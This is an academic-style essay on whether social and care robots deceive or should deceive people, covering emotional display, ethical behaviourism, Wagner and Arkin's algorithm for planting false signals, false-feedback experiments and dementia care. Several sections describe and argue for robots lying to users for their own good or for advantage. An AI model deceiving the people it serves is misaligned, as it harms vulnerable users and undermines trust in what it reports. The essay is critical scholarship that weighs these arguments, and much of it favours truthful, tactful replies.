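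A defender of Paro can still say that leaving a mistake alone is not as bad as causing one. Sorell and Draper can go further because, according to the Sharkeys, they think robot deception is wrong only when it is meant to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own ends. A carer who wants a frightened patient to sleep has no such aim. But their 2014 ethical framework gives priority to users' own choices, and they wrote it for older people with nearly full cognitive capacity, so it offers little guidance about a patient who cannot understand what she would be choosing.

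### Emotional robots and stage magic

People who call emotional robots deceptive may mean at least three things: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, or that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher now at the University of Vienna, separates these meanings in an early paper, *Are emotional robots deceptive?*

He quickly dismisses the charge about intention. Intentions require consciousness, which present robots lack, and designers usually just want the robot to feel natural to interact with. Even a designer who means to create an illusion may do nothing wrong, since nobody objects to children's films in which bears and rabbits talk.

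A robot's emotions might be called "unreal" because their origin is artificial. Coeckelbergh grants that they are artificial, but so are those of characters in films and games, and most people accept emotional engagement with them. A robot's emotions might also be called unreal because they do not express an inner self. He replies that a robot has no inner self for its expressions to contradict, and that Buddhist and Taoist thinkers have doubted whether humans have one. He regards the demand for authentic feeling as a fairly recent Romantic ideal and suggests asking instead whether an emotional response is appropriate to the situation.

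As for pretending, he points out that a robot appears as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and denies that the laboratory view must be the true one. He also asks whether it is always relevant to tell a man who loves his robot that it is only a machine. Critics call it paternalistic to give old people robots for their own good, but philosophers may be just as paternalistic when they tell happy users that their experience is an illusion.

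Separating the complaints is useful because a reply to one often does not answer the others. But Coeckelbergh's treatment of unreal emotions misses the most obvious meaning. When people say that a robot's concern is unreal, they usually mean that nothing in the robot feels concerned. Doubts about the inner self do not answer this, since a Buddhist who denies that there is a self does not deny that toothache hurts. Coeckelbergh's practical advice is more cautious than his philosophy. He recommends that, for now, designers who want people to trust their robots build ones that do not provoke the complaint.

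Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, develops the comparison with entertainment. He starts from Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who worked for Apple and compared interface design with stage magic in 1993. The audience sees the impossible happen, while the magician knows how the trick works. Tognazzini considered this honest as long as magicians do not claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. Designers may likewise create a warm and intelligent character, provided users understand that the computer behind it is "nothing but a very fast idiot". This is close to the reasoning behind the fourth principle, which allowed the illusion if users could lift the curtain.

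Coeckelbergh thinks Tognazzini makes the audience too passive. Someone who chats with a companion robot helps create the companionship, together with the designer, the robot and perhaps a company that wants her data. Users can do this even with a vacuum cleaner that nobody built to win affection. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* calls this "emergent" anthropomorphism, as opposed to the "aligned" kind that designers aim for.

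He would therefore describe human and machine as performing together, and drop the words "illusion" and "deception". If someone protests that the robot's emotions are not real, the performance has failed for that person. This is a problem if the maker claimed that the robot had emotions, but not if everybody knew it was a show. The ethical question is whether the performance is good for the people in it. He asks, for instance, whether young children should take part in a story of companionship with a robot. He holds users partly responsible for the result, but adds that some people have more power than others to deceive or perform.

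Sharkey and Sharkey reply that the comparison suits people who know something about robots and can enjoy the trick while wondering how it works. It suits very young children and people with cognitive limitations much less well. Even for healthy adults, a robot in the kitchen differs from a magic show because it has no ticket, stage or closing time. Natale, in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, uses the term "banal deception" for everyday illusions that people do not think of as deception but that are integral to how they experience media. This term seems to describe the kitchen robot better, and it keeps the word "deception", which Coeckelbergh would give up.

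Coeckelbergh's approach also has trouble with plain facts. The widower's daughter either rang today or did not, whatever he and his robot perform together. Coeckelbergh therefore needs to distinguish truth from appearance for some of what a robot says, and has to explain why "I missed you" should be exempt. He might answer that a phone log can show whether she rang, while there is no comparable way to check whether a robot missed someone.

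### Emotional cues without false beliefs

Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, argue that treating a thing as humanlike is primarily a way of interacting with it, not a theory about what it is. In their example, a friend who lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is a bit temperamental is telling you to be careful. He does not think the saw has moods. Likewise, a driver who says that her car broke down on purpose does not think it hates her. She now has to deal with the car rather than simply use it.

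They extend this to emotion. Sherry Turkle wrote that "simulated love is never love", and Damiano and Dumouchel think her view depends on an idea inherited from Descartes, that an emotion is a private event and a smile or frown is a public report of it, which can be true or false. They instead see emotional expression as a means of coordination. One person's smile changes how another feels and what she is inclined to do, her reaction changes the first person in turn, and neither has to work out what is going on inside the other. Engineers can build a robot to take part in such exchanges. Its smile then affects people directly without reporting a feeling, so it cannot report one falsely. They conclude that "applied anthropomorphism does not require any false beliefs".

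Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, also argues that anthropomorphism comes from interaction, not from belief, since adults sometimes treat things as humanlike while knowing that they have no minds. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such a reaction an "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes, as when a visitor trembles on a glass floor that she is sure will hold her.

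This is a serious problem for Robert Sparrow's argument that anyone who really loves a robot must believe, at least subconsciously, that it loves them back. An automatic response explains the same behaviour without a hidden delusion. It also fits the behaviour of the children who had just seen how the robot Cog worked and still competed for its attention.

The argument shows only that emotional cues can work without false beliefs. Damiano and Dumouchel concede that treating things as humanlike will in many cases lead people to form beliefs about their mental states, which may or may not be true. An owner who worries about leaving a robot alone has formed such a belief, unlike the man with the temperamental jigsaw, who doesn't worry about leaving it alone in the shed. Studies of users are needed to find out how many owners do this.

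If a robot's cues bypass people's beliefs, the robot may manipulate its owner without deceiving anyone, because, as Cohen points out, people can play on someone's emotions openly.

Damiano and Dumouchel also object on practical grounds that critics who treat all simulated feeling as fraud cannot distinguish a robot that helps autistic children develop social skills from a sex robot built to simulate rape. Calling the sex robot fake may even seem to excuse it, because nobody gets hurt. They would rather examine each design and what it does to people. This is a fair criticism of blanket condemnation, but not of the Sharkeys, who already judge robots by their effects.

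### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher takes the question of inner feeling more seriously. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it. She cannot feel it, so she has to judge by what he says and does, and if his behaviour did not fit his declarations she would be right to doubt them. He argues that people are in her position with robots. On his view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in believing that it does, and perhaps even obliged to.

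Danaher claims only that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has when deciding how to treat others. He does not say that love is just loving behaviour, and he takes no position on what minds ultimately are. On his theory, a person who attributes a feeling to a robot can be right or wrong, whereas Damiano and Dumouchel, as Danaher reads them, judge an emotional cue by how well it helps two parties coordinate.

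Danaher considers two other kinds of evidence that might outweigh behaviour. One is biology, since a dog is made of living tissue and a robot is not. He sees no reason why this should matter if the robot's whimpering is otherwise just as convincing. The other is the brain, but he replies that some people with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the skull, lack much of the usual brain tissue and yet behave much like anyone else, and nobody concludes that their feelings are fake. He thinks we would take a person's behaviour seriously even if they turned out to have no brain tissue at all, though such a person may be impossible. Where there is doubt, he would rather include too many beings in the moral community than too few.

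If this is right, a robot's expression of affection does not break the norms for such signals just because it comes from a robot, so superficial-state deception usually does not meet the second condition of Danaher's own definition.

The appeal to caution does not fully support his conclusion. If a robot might be able to suffer, it makes sense to treat it kindly, because kindness takes little effort and cruelty could be terrible. But a lonely man who wonders whether his robot cares about him faces a different risk. If he wrongly decides that it does, he harms himself, perhaps by neglecting people who really do care. Caution gives him a reason not to kick the robot, but it does not justify counting it as a friend.

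A deeper difficulty is that a person can have excellent evidence for a belief and still be deceived. A shopkeeper who accepts a perfectly forged banknote acts reasonably, and good forgeries deceive because they justify the belief that they are genuine. So even if a robot's behaviour entitles its user to believe that it loves her, someone may still have deceived her. Danaher could reply that a banknote can be checked against the mint's records, whereas nobody can check a feeling directly. But since his theory leaves open which beings have feelings, this reply seems to show only that we cannot tell whether the robot's signal is false.

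### Whether it matters how the robot was built

Suppose an engineer reads a robot's program and finds an instruction to play a whimper whenever someone unplugs the charger. The instruction fully explains the whimper without any reference to distress. Her finding therefore seems relevant to whether the robot is distressed.

Danaher's replies about tissue and brains do not cover this case, because the engineer discovered what causes the robot's behaviour, not what it is made of. The person with hydrocephalus is a poor comparison, since nobody wrote that person's reactions in advance. If Danaher's partner found out that he had read every tender remark from a script supplied by a company, she would revise her opinion of him, even though the remarks would be just as tender. Jilles Smids made a similar objection in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020). He argued that people infer minds as the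 best explanation of behaviour, so facts about a robot's design are relevant to the inference.

A behaviourist could answer that evolution also shaped human signals to influence others. Babies cry because crying brings help, and nobody thinks this makes their distress fake. But the usual explanation of a baby's cry includes distress, unlike the explanation of whimper number four. The behaviourist could also say that ordinary users never see the code. That may excuse the users, but not a manufacturer that knows why the robot whimpers and profits when customers take the whimper for suffering.

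Language models complicate the matter because nobody writes their sentences in advance. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023) discuss Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided after talking with the company's LaMDA model that it was a sentient person. They explain that such models produce the words they calculate to be most likely to come next, based on huge amounts of human language. People who miss each other often say so, so a model trained on what they wrote can produce "I missed you" whether or not it can miss anyone. The sentence is therefore much weaker evidence of feeling when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem.

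Knowing how a model was trained does not settle the question as clearly as the line of code did. It explains where the model's phrases came from, but not fully what happens inside the model when it uses them. This is a good reason to distrust the words as evidence of feeling, but it does not prove that feeling is absent. Companies also shape a model's manner after this basic training. If a company instructs its robot to sound affectionate because that keeps subscribers, the explanation of "I missed you" is again fairly close to that of whimper number four.

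### Complete and consistent behaviour

Danaher thinks people should credit a robot with an ability or feeling only if its behaviour is complete, meaning that it includes most of what normally goes with that ability or feeling, and consistent, meaning that the robot does not contradict it at other times. Painted eyes, for example, should not persuade anyone that a robot can see. People should check whether it can describe what they look like, name the colours they are wearing and follow them around the room with its gaze.

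Paro falls far short of this test for affection. Sorell and Draper describe a robot that moves its tail, opens and closes its eyes, reacts to stroking, hitting and voices, and learns which actions its user likes. This is a small part of what a dog does for someone it is fond of. Danaher would call Paro's affection incomplete, and he denies that incomplete affection is false. But painted eyes are also an incomplete display of sight, and he agrees that they can mislead people. He needs to explain why a few affectionate movements are not misleading in the same way.

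Robots that use language models are much better at conversation than earlier robots. In 2014 Sorell and Draper put "conversational" in inverted commas when they described the Care-O-bot, whereas ElliQ can now answer remarks that nobody anticipated. But affection between people also involves giving things up for each other, and a robot with no needs or plans of its own has nothing to give up. Nyholm and colleagues mention Aimee van Wynsberghe's related argument that robots cannot truly reciprocate, and that a relationship that depends on their appearing to do so is founded on deception.

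Consistency may be even harder. A robot might tell its owner at breakfast that it missed her, then explain at lunch, when she asks, that it is a machine and has no feelings. By Danaher's standard, the lunchtime answer counts against the breakfast greeting. Or the robot might declare its devotion for two years and fall silent when she stops paying. A human companion who did that would look like a false friend. One could object that the company ended the relationship, not the robot, but then it is hard to say whether the devotion was the robot's or the company's.

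Ethical behaviourism is therefore a better defence of robots that nobody has built yet than of those now on sale. Danaher accepts that a robot that passed the test could be a genuine friend, and his argument about caution implies that people, including its owner, could have duties towards it. An owner who hired a house-sitter to keep that robot company might then just be treating it decently.

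## The case that robots should sometimes deceive for a person's good

With funding from the US Office of Naval Research, Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin built a robot at the Georgia Institute of Technology that lays a false trail and hides somewhere else. This is plainly deception, whereas philosophers can argue about whether a robot's whimper deceives anyone. Wagner and Arkin's running example was a robot hiding from soldiers who have attacked its base, but they thought deception might also help robots calm a panicking disaster victim or get a patient to cooperate. Arkin's group later studied robots that deceive a person for that person's own good, and two robot ethicists have argued that robots will need to deceive in this way to get along with people at all.

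### How a robot decides to deceive

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) use a definition of deception from biology, "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". They derive two conditions from it: the robot's success must depend on what the other party does, and the two must have different goals. A robot gains nothing by fooling someone whose choices don't affect it, and it has no need to fool a teammate, because the truth helps them both.

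The robot checks these conditions with a table of payoffs, which lists what each party gains or loses under every combination of their actions. It uses the table to calculate how much its own result depends on the other party and how well their interests agree. It deceives if dependence is high enough and agreement is low enough. Under Wagner and Arkin's thresholds, the robot would deceive in a purely competitive game but not in a cooperative one. Of 1,000 randomly generated situations, 19.1 per cent met the conditions, and simulated agents that deceived in those situations did significantly better overall than agents that never deceived.

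The robot must then choose a false signal. Suppose it is hiding in the leftmost of three corridors, and a searcher gains 10 points for finding it and loses 10 for missing it.

1. The robot identifies the choice that would hurt it most, which is a search of the left corridor.
2. It works out what the searcher would have to believe in order to go elsewhere. It subtracts 20 points from the left corridor and adds 20 to the others, so that left now looks like a loss of 10 and the others look like a gain of 10.
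3. It goes through the signals it could fake, such as tracks, sounds and heat, and predicts how each would change the searcher's beliefs. If all three pointed to the right corridor, it would expect the searcher to go right with a probability of 93 per cent.
4. It produces the signal that should bring the searcher closest to the desired beliefs, and hides.

The prediction depends on knowing what the searcher can sense, since false tracks do not fool a robot that cannot see. In simulations, the hider could ask up to three questions about the searcher's sensors, and the searcher always answered honestly. The deception succeeded 78 per cent of the time with no questions and 95 per cent with all three.

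Wagner and Arkin also ran 20 trials with small wheeled robots called Rovios. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and the hider learned which ones it usually knocked over on each route. It then set off towards one place, knocked over markers on the way and changed course. A second Rovio looked at the fallen markers and searched the hiding place they suggested. The deception worked in 15 trials and failed in five because of driving errors. The hider missed the markers altogether in two of those trials, and in the other three it hit one that gave away its real position.

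A searcher that guessed would have missed the hider about 13 times in 20, so 15 misses is a modest result, although a hider that drove straight to its hiding place would often have left a trail leading there. The searcher was also a machine that treated the markers as accurate. The trials therefore show that a robot can plan and carry out a deception, but they are poor evidence of how well it would work on people.

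### Deception for the benefit of the deceived

A definition that requires deception to benefit the communicator excludes most lies told for the deceived person's good. *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human–robot interaction; Shim, 2013) includes them. It sorts cases into eight types by whether the robot deceives a human or something else, whether the deception is meant to benefit the robot or the deceived party, and whether the robot deceives through its body or its behaviour. A soft robot that changes colour to blend into its surroundings deceives people through its body for its own benefit. A rehabilitation machine deceives patients for their benefit if it understates how much force they are using, so that they push harder. The scheme also treats a robot sheepdog that fools sheep as acting for the sheep's benefit, though that benefit is debatable.

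Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, argue that social robots should deceive people only for those people's benefit. As human precedents, they cite doctors who give placebos, rescuers who understate how badly someone is hurt, and a German nursing home with a fake bus stop outside for residents with Alzheimer's disease who wander off to catch a bus home.

Their design borrows the ideas of method, motive and opportunity from criminology. The method is to suppress an honest gesture or replace it with its opposite, so that a robot with bad news stands neutrally or acts happy. In *Robot Deception*, Shim proposes that the robot judge motive and opportunity by keeping a record of past situations and of which actions helped or harmed the person it deceived.

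Shim and Arkin tested false encouragement on 34 people with an average age of 69. The participants sorted pills into weekly organisers while listening to a recording of strings of letters. When the recording stopped, at random points, they had to name the third letter from the end. Nao, a small humanoid robot, responded to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture. Half the participants always got accurate feedback. With the other half, the robot also acted happy about wrong answers once a person had made more than two mistakes. It did this about twice per person.

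The deceived participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. But they did no better on the letter questions. They averaged 5.3 correct answers out of ten, against 6.6 in the honest group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shim and Arkin suggest that the deceived participants were more engaged, but people who think they are doing well may try less hard. The robot gave feedback only on the letters, so the experiment did not test what happens when a robot praises badly sorted pills.

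### Why a robot might need to lie

Isaac and Bridewell, whose theory of deceptive speech Danaher widened, think that sociable robots will need the ability to deceive. They made the case in a 2017 book chapter called "White Lies and Silver Tongues", and explained it in an interview with Gizmodo. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A speaker deceives by breaking a standing norm of conversation, such as "be truthful" or "be polite", to serve an ulterior motive.
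2. The motive decides whether the deception is wrong. A seller who misrepresents a worn-out car wants the buyer's money, while someone who praises a colleague's haircut wants the colleague to feel liked.
3. Robots that work closely with people will meet both kinds of deception, so they need to recognise it and work out the motive.
4. They will also meet situations in which a good motive outweighs truthfulness, and should then deceive.

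Bridewell illustrates the third step with a seller who claims that a car's high mileage means it will last a long time. To detect the lie, a robot would have to represent both its own belief about mileage and the seller's, since the seller might be honestly mistaken. It would also need to consider what the seller stands to gain. A robot that can do all this has most of the abilities it needs to lie well.

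Isaac's most dramatic example for the fourth step is a murderer who demands to know where his intended victim is. A robot could send him the wrong way if it were able to lie, but otherwise it could only keep quiet. Arkin describes the wider disagreement, without taking a side, in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018). He writes that Kant's categorical imperative makes lying fundamentally wrong, but that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can approve of a lie that calms a panicking person or helps in the care of someone with dementia.

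The case of the murderer is a good counterexample to a rule against all lies, but it doesn't show whether a robot may lie to a person, such as a patient, for that person's own good. The robot deceives the murderer to protect someone else, and the murderer has no claim to the robot's help.

The haircut is a closer comparison. Isaac says such compliments work because they show that colleagues care about each other, whether or not they like the haircut. If the robot cares about nobody, its compliment also falsely implies that it cares about the person. Bridewell seems to accept something like this. He says that any robot that signals humanlike emotions would be deceptive, since nobody knows whether robots can have emotions.

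The second step is the hardest to apply to a product, because a company may have several motives for one remark. It might have a robot tell its owner that he looks well both to cheer him up and to keep him subscribing. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner instead classifies lies by their consequences. He calls a lie prosocial if it tends to help the hearer at the liar's expense, and deceptive if it helps the liar at the hearer's expense. The compliment could help both the owner and the company, so it fits neither category well. Wagner also points out that Isaac and Bridewell had not tested their framework in a working agent.

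### The man and his pills

Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, is more cautious. He begins with users who know little about robotics and overestimate what their robot can do, and asks whether it is wrong for a manufacturer to mislead them. He analyses trust, autonomy and how deceptive behaviour erodes trust in communication, and from this derives four criteria that a robot's deception must meet to be permissible. He thinks deception is morally recommended in some cases.

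Rosalind Abdool has developed conditions for human caregivers deciding whether to deceive a patient. She treats the patient's mental capacity and the risk of serious distrust as constraints. The caregiver must also have a significant chance of helping the patient and no plausible alternative with a better balance of benefit and harm.

Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease is learning to fill his weekly pill organiser. He puts half the pills in the wrong compartments, gets frustrated and wants to stop. His robot tells him he got nearly all of them right so that he will keep practising.

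The lie could both help and harm the man's autonomy. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, note that people who can sort their own pills are more independent, and that embarrassment can make patients refuse training. But the man may conclude from the lie that he is ready to manage his medicine alone. The robot would then have made him more willing to act independently while depriving him of the information he needs to do so safely.

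The effect on trust is a clearer reason not to lie. The man relies on the robot to tell him whether the pills are in the right place, and probably assumes that a machine counts accurately. If his daughter finds the mistakes in the organiser, he will have reason to doubt the robot when it warns him that he has already taken his evening dose.

The benefit is uncertain too. Shim and Arkin's false feedback reduced frustration but did not improve scores, and they did not test whether it kept people practising longer. A robot might also be able to encourage the man truthfully, for example by praising his persistence. If he understands what the pills are for, his mental capacity is a further reason to tell him how he did.

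The lie as described therefore seems unjustified. A milder exaggeration might be acceptable if he were practising with sweets, a therapist could see his real score, and someone told him the truth before he handled any medicine, because his false belief would then be unlikely to hurt him.

### Pills compared with a board game

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked people about a similar case and compared it with letting a frustrated child win at Connect Four, either by playing badly on purpose or by allowing the child to cheat. In the mild version of each story, the older adult or child had made one mistake. In the serious version, the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row.

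One hundred members of the public gave their own opinions in an online survey, and twenty-two ethics experts said what each of five ethical theories would recommend. The experts could say they were uncertain. Chen and colleagues excluded those answers, which made up 22 per cent of the responses about pills and 38 per cent of those about the game.

In the mild version, the only statistically significant difference was in the experts' answers under the ethics of care, a theory that emphasises relationships and people's needs. They accepted deceiving the child more readily than deceiving the older adult. The difference in the public's answers narrowly missed significance. In the serious version, the public was clearly less willing to accept deception about the pills than about the game. So were the experts under every theory (including utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism)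 except social justice theory.

The worse the man does, the more he may need encouragement, but the more dangerous it becomes for him to believe a kind lie that he did well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the possible consequences explain the result.

One limit of the survey is that its stories differ in the characters' ages as well as in risk. Cruz and colleagues later added stories about an older adult playing Connect Four and a child learning to swim, whose teacher falsely promises to catch her. They found that both risk and age affected people's judgements, but warned that other differences between the stories could also have affected them.

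### Paternalism and consent

Lying to a competent adult for his own good is paternalistic because it takes a decision away from him. Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* holds that care robots should preserve older people's autonomy, which some are already losing, and that manipulation is never justified. Arkin (2010) recognised a similar danger, listing "arrogant assumptions (I know what you want)" among the problems in his slides for a talk on robots in elder care.

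Under Wagner and Arkin's method, a robot deceives only when its interests conflict with the other party's. If a designer gave the robot the man's own preferences, there would be no conflict and so no reason to lie. To make it lie for his benefit, the designer must give it a different goal. For instance, the robot might get points if the man continues when he wants to stop. Choosing that goal is the paternalistic step, because somebody else decides what is good for him.

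A defender could reply that the man wants to stop now but also wants to manage his own medicine, and that the lie serves the second wish, which he cares about more. This is a good reply if he chose that goal himself, but much weaker if a care home chose it to save staff time.

The reply works best in emergencies. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner suggest in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that a rescue robot may have to deceive a panicking victim to act morally. Almost anyone trapped in a collapsed building wants to get out alive, and there may be no time to discuss it. But Arkin and colleagues give the same justification for deceiving patients with Alzheimer's disease so that they receive proper treatment. That deception may go on for years, and a patient who refuses treatment may really object to it.

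People can agree to a general policy in advance, though nobody can ask for their consent to a particular lie without giving it away. When the man sets up his robot, he could tell it to keep him cheerful and not to mention his score unless he asks. A rehabilitation patient could agree to use a machine that sometimes understates her effort. But both would then know to discount what the machine tells them, so the encouragement might not work as well.

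Someone with advanced dementia can no longer agree to such a policy, although a carer could have asked them earlier. Relatives can decide on the person's behalf, but they have interests of their own. For example, a son may find it easier to leave if the robot tells his mother he is coming back in an hour.

### Whether the robot can tell that a lie will help

A robot with a good goal can still do harm if it misjudges the effect of a lie. Wagner and Arkin say that predicting how information will change someone's beliefs is a challenging and open problem. Their simulated hider needed only three yes-or-no facts about its opponent. A robot would need to know more than that to help the man by deceiving him, including how discouraged he is, whether he would have carried on without the lie, and what he will do once he believes he can sort his pills.

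Shim's record of past cases might improve the robot's guesses, but immediate benefits are much easier to record than later harms. A robot can see at once that the man has cheered up. If he takes the wrong dose three weeks later, people may not connect the mistake with the praise. A robot that learned from such a record could lie more and more often, because nearly every lie would seem to have helped.

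Bridewell says nobody has to believe what a robot tells them, since people weigh a statement's source, context and content before they accept it. This is reasonable for someone buying a car, but the man is being trained because he cannot yet tell whether his pills are in the right place. If he did doubt the robot's praise, the praise would probably not encourage him.

### One lie in every unit

A manufacturer that programs a white lie into a robot makes a decision for every customer, whereas a nurse who tells the same lie decides for one patient, whom she probably knows. If 100,000 robots exaggerated their owners' success, and this led one owner in a thousand to take the wrong medicine, 100 people would be at risk. A nurse can also stop if her patient starts to look overconfident, but if one robot misses the warning signs, others with the same program probably will too.

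The effects of discovery would spread in the same way. A patient who catches a nurse in a lie may stop trusting her, or perhaps the ward, but when a newspaper reports that a popular robot inflates its praise, every owner learns that its praise is unreliable, including those to whom it has told only the truth. Arkin warns that people may become unable to believe their own devices. He also wonders how anyone could make sure that a robot deceives only in the setting its designers intended.

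One advantage of mass production is that a company could log every lie its robots told, compare the results with those of honest robots, and end the policy of lying in all of them with one update. A hospital could not do this with its nurses' white lies. But the company would have to check for harm as carefully as it measured customer satisfaction, and it would have less control over what the robots said if a language model composed their encouragement.

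## The case for robots that are truthful and tactful

The robot could have given the man with the pill organiser a true reason to keep practising instead of inventing one. If his morning pills were all in the right place, it could have told him so and then helped him with the evening ones. People who take the middle position on robot deception generalise from cases like this. They accept that white lies are useful, but think a speaker can get most of the same benefits by choosing which truths to say, when to say them and how. If they are right, a robot can be truthful with very little loss, and people can keep relying on what it tells them about doses, visitors and phone calls.

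It is hard to measure how many white lies have a truthful alternative, but sorting them by purpose gives a rough check. *TactfulToM* (2025), a set of conversations for testing whether language models understand white lies, groups them by five motives: getting out of a social obligation, protecting someone's imagination, soothing, building confidence, and hiding a mistake. Someone who wants to skip a dinner can decline warmly without inventing a sick aunt. Soothing and encouragement usually have truthful versions too. A parent whose child asks about Father Christmas can ask what the child thinks, though this will only work for a few years. Hiding a mistake is the exception, because its purpose is to keep someone believing something false. A care robot generally shouldn't do that anyway, since somebody may need to correct the mistake.

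A robot can mislead someone without saying anything false, so truthfulness has to mean more than avoiding false statements. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) offers a stricter standard, on which people act honestly towards someone when their actions are suited to building or maintaining trust because they give that person good reasons to trust them to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. On this account, honesty comes in degrees, and an honest act may fail to win trust. A suspicious patient, for example, may doubt a doctor who has given her good reasons for trust. If the robot praised the morning pills and let the man think the evening ones were fine too, it would say nothing false, but it would give him good reason to trust it less.

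### Indurkhya's five approaches

*Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots* (Indurkhya, 2023) sets out five ways a robot could handle an awkward truth and applies the first three to the same invented cases. Jane, who is learning to walk again after breaking her leg, tells her robot Casper that she is doing terribly. Jack, an anxious driver, asks his robot Gabby what another driver meant by a gesture, which was obscene. Karen, who is in her nineties, asks her robot Carla whether her test results have come. They have, and they show that she is dying of cancer.

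| Approach | Casper to Jane | Gabby to Jack | Carla to Karen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | She is walking 10% slower than yesterday | The driver gave him the finger | The results came yesterday, and she has three months to live |
| Outright deception | She is doing great, and walking 5% faster | The driver was waving hello | The results came, and she seems to be fine |
| Tactful deception | She is doing great, and her posture is 5% better | The driver was pointing to his sunroof | Carla will check later; would she like some tea? |
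| Tact without deception | She is slower today, but her posture is better; is she in pain? | The driver was annoyed about something, and has gone | The results are in; shall Carla ring the doctor, who can go through them with her? |

The last row is not one of Indurkhya's approaches. His other two are nudging, which means steering people by the way their choices are designed, and self-deception, in which users knowingly treat a machine as if it were sentient. He gives no sample replies for either.

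He calls tactful deception "perhaps the most effective strategy" for Casper and Carla. He thinks robots should generally avoid outright deception because it erodes trust, though it may be justified when someone is terminally ill, or when the truth would hurt and not knowing it would do no harm, as with Jack. But he concludes that a robot should be able to use all five approaches rather than rely on one, and should perhaps tell the truth most of the time.

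His examples of "tactful deception" are of three different kinds. Casper adds a true detail about posture to a doubtful "great". Gabby's remark about the sunroof is a lie, just as "waving hello" is. Carla says nothing false if she does check later, but she leads Karen to believe that the results have not arrived. All three replies are gentle and leave the hearer with a false belief. A tactful reply without deception is just as gentle but is meant to leave the hearer with a true belief, even if it is less detailed than it could be.

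Indurkhya defines "no deception" as objective, truthful and unemotional, which leaves no place for replies that are both truthful and kind and makes honesty look colder than it has to be. His own appendix contains such a reply. When he put the three cases to ChatGPT, it suggested that Carla tell Karen how sorry she was, say that the cancer had advanced considerably, and offer to support her. For Jack, ChatGPT suggested a lie, that Gabby had not quite caught what the driver meant.

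He also warns that tact is probably the hardest approach to build, because the robot has to know the user's background and history. Truthful tact is harder still, because Casper can't make up an improvement in Jane's posture and has to find something that has really improved.

### How speakers soften a message

Paul Grice's theory of conversation, which Isaac and Bridewell used to explain deception, also explains why a truthful speaker can leave things out. Grice set out the usual expectations of conversation as four maxims:

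- Quantity: say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

The first maxim means that Casper doesn't have to tell Jane every measurement it has taken. Grice also allowed speakers to opt out openly, for instance by saying that they can't discuss something.

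But because hearers expect speakers to follow the maxims, they infer meaning from what speakers leave out. In Grice's best-known example, a philosophy teacher writes a reference for a student and says only that his English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader sees that the teacher must know more, and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this kind of suggested meaning an implicature. The teacher breaks the maxim of quantity openly and wants the reader to notice, but a speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is likely to mislead the hearer.

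Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who developed the standard theory of politeness, explain why people bother with all this. Everyone has what they call "face", which has two sides. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Criticism, requests and refusals threaten one or both. How much they threaten depends on the speakers' relative power, how well they know each other, and how much the speaker is asking. Brown and Levinson describe four ways to deliver a threatening message, and the robot could use any of them with the man and his pills:

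- Bald on record, which is direct: "Half of these are in the wrong place."
- Positive politeness, which appeals to friendship or approval: "We've got the mornings right. Let's fix the evenings."
- Negative politeness, which apologises for intruding: "Sorry to stop you. Could you check the evening row again?"
- Off record, which only hints: "Those evening tablets look very alike."

All four can be true. The first three make it clear that something needs fixing, but the hint works only if the man understands it. If he doesn't, he may take the wrong pills. Politeness doesn't guarantee truth, though. Brown and Levinson list white lies among the ways of avoiding disagreement, so a designer who simply copied human manners would copy some of the lies too.

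### "When will John be home?"

The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, held an inquiry into lying in dementia care. Its panel of 21 people, two of whom had dementia, met ten times and heard from 18 witnesses. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2022), the report on the inquiry, follows a care-home resident called Nora, who keeps asking for her husband John, who is dead. Suppose Nora asks a robot when he will be home.

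The robot could tell Nora bluntly that John died six years ago. She would then believe the truth, but she would feel as if she were hearing it for the first time. The Alzheimer's Society's *Difficult questions and telling the truth to a person with dementia* warns that people with poor short-term memory may go through this shock every time someone tells them. The grief may also last after she forgets the news. Guzmán-Vélez's *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* describes patients who stayed sad for more than half an hour after watching sad films, even when they had no conscious memory of the films. Nora could end up miserable without knowing why, and still be waiting for John.

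If the robot lies and tells her he will be home at six, she believes he is alive. That may calm her until six. *Care That Matters* records a similar exchange in a nursing home. A confused resident had dressed to go out and asked where her husband was. Staff told her he was at the cottage with their son, though he had died several years earlier. Staff there said they felt forced to keep up the lie when relatives hid the truth from a resident.

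The robot could mislead Nora with a true statement, such as "He always got in at six." She would probably conclude that he will get in at six today, which is what the lie would have led her to believe. The only difference is that the robot would not have said anything false, which protects the manufacturer more than Nora.

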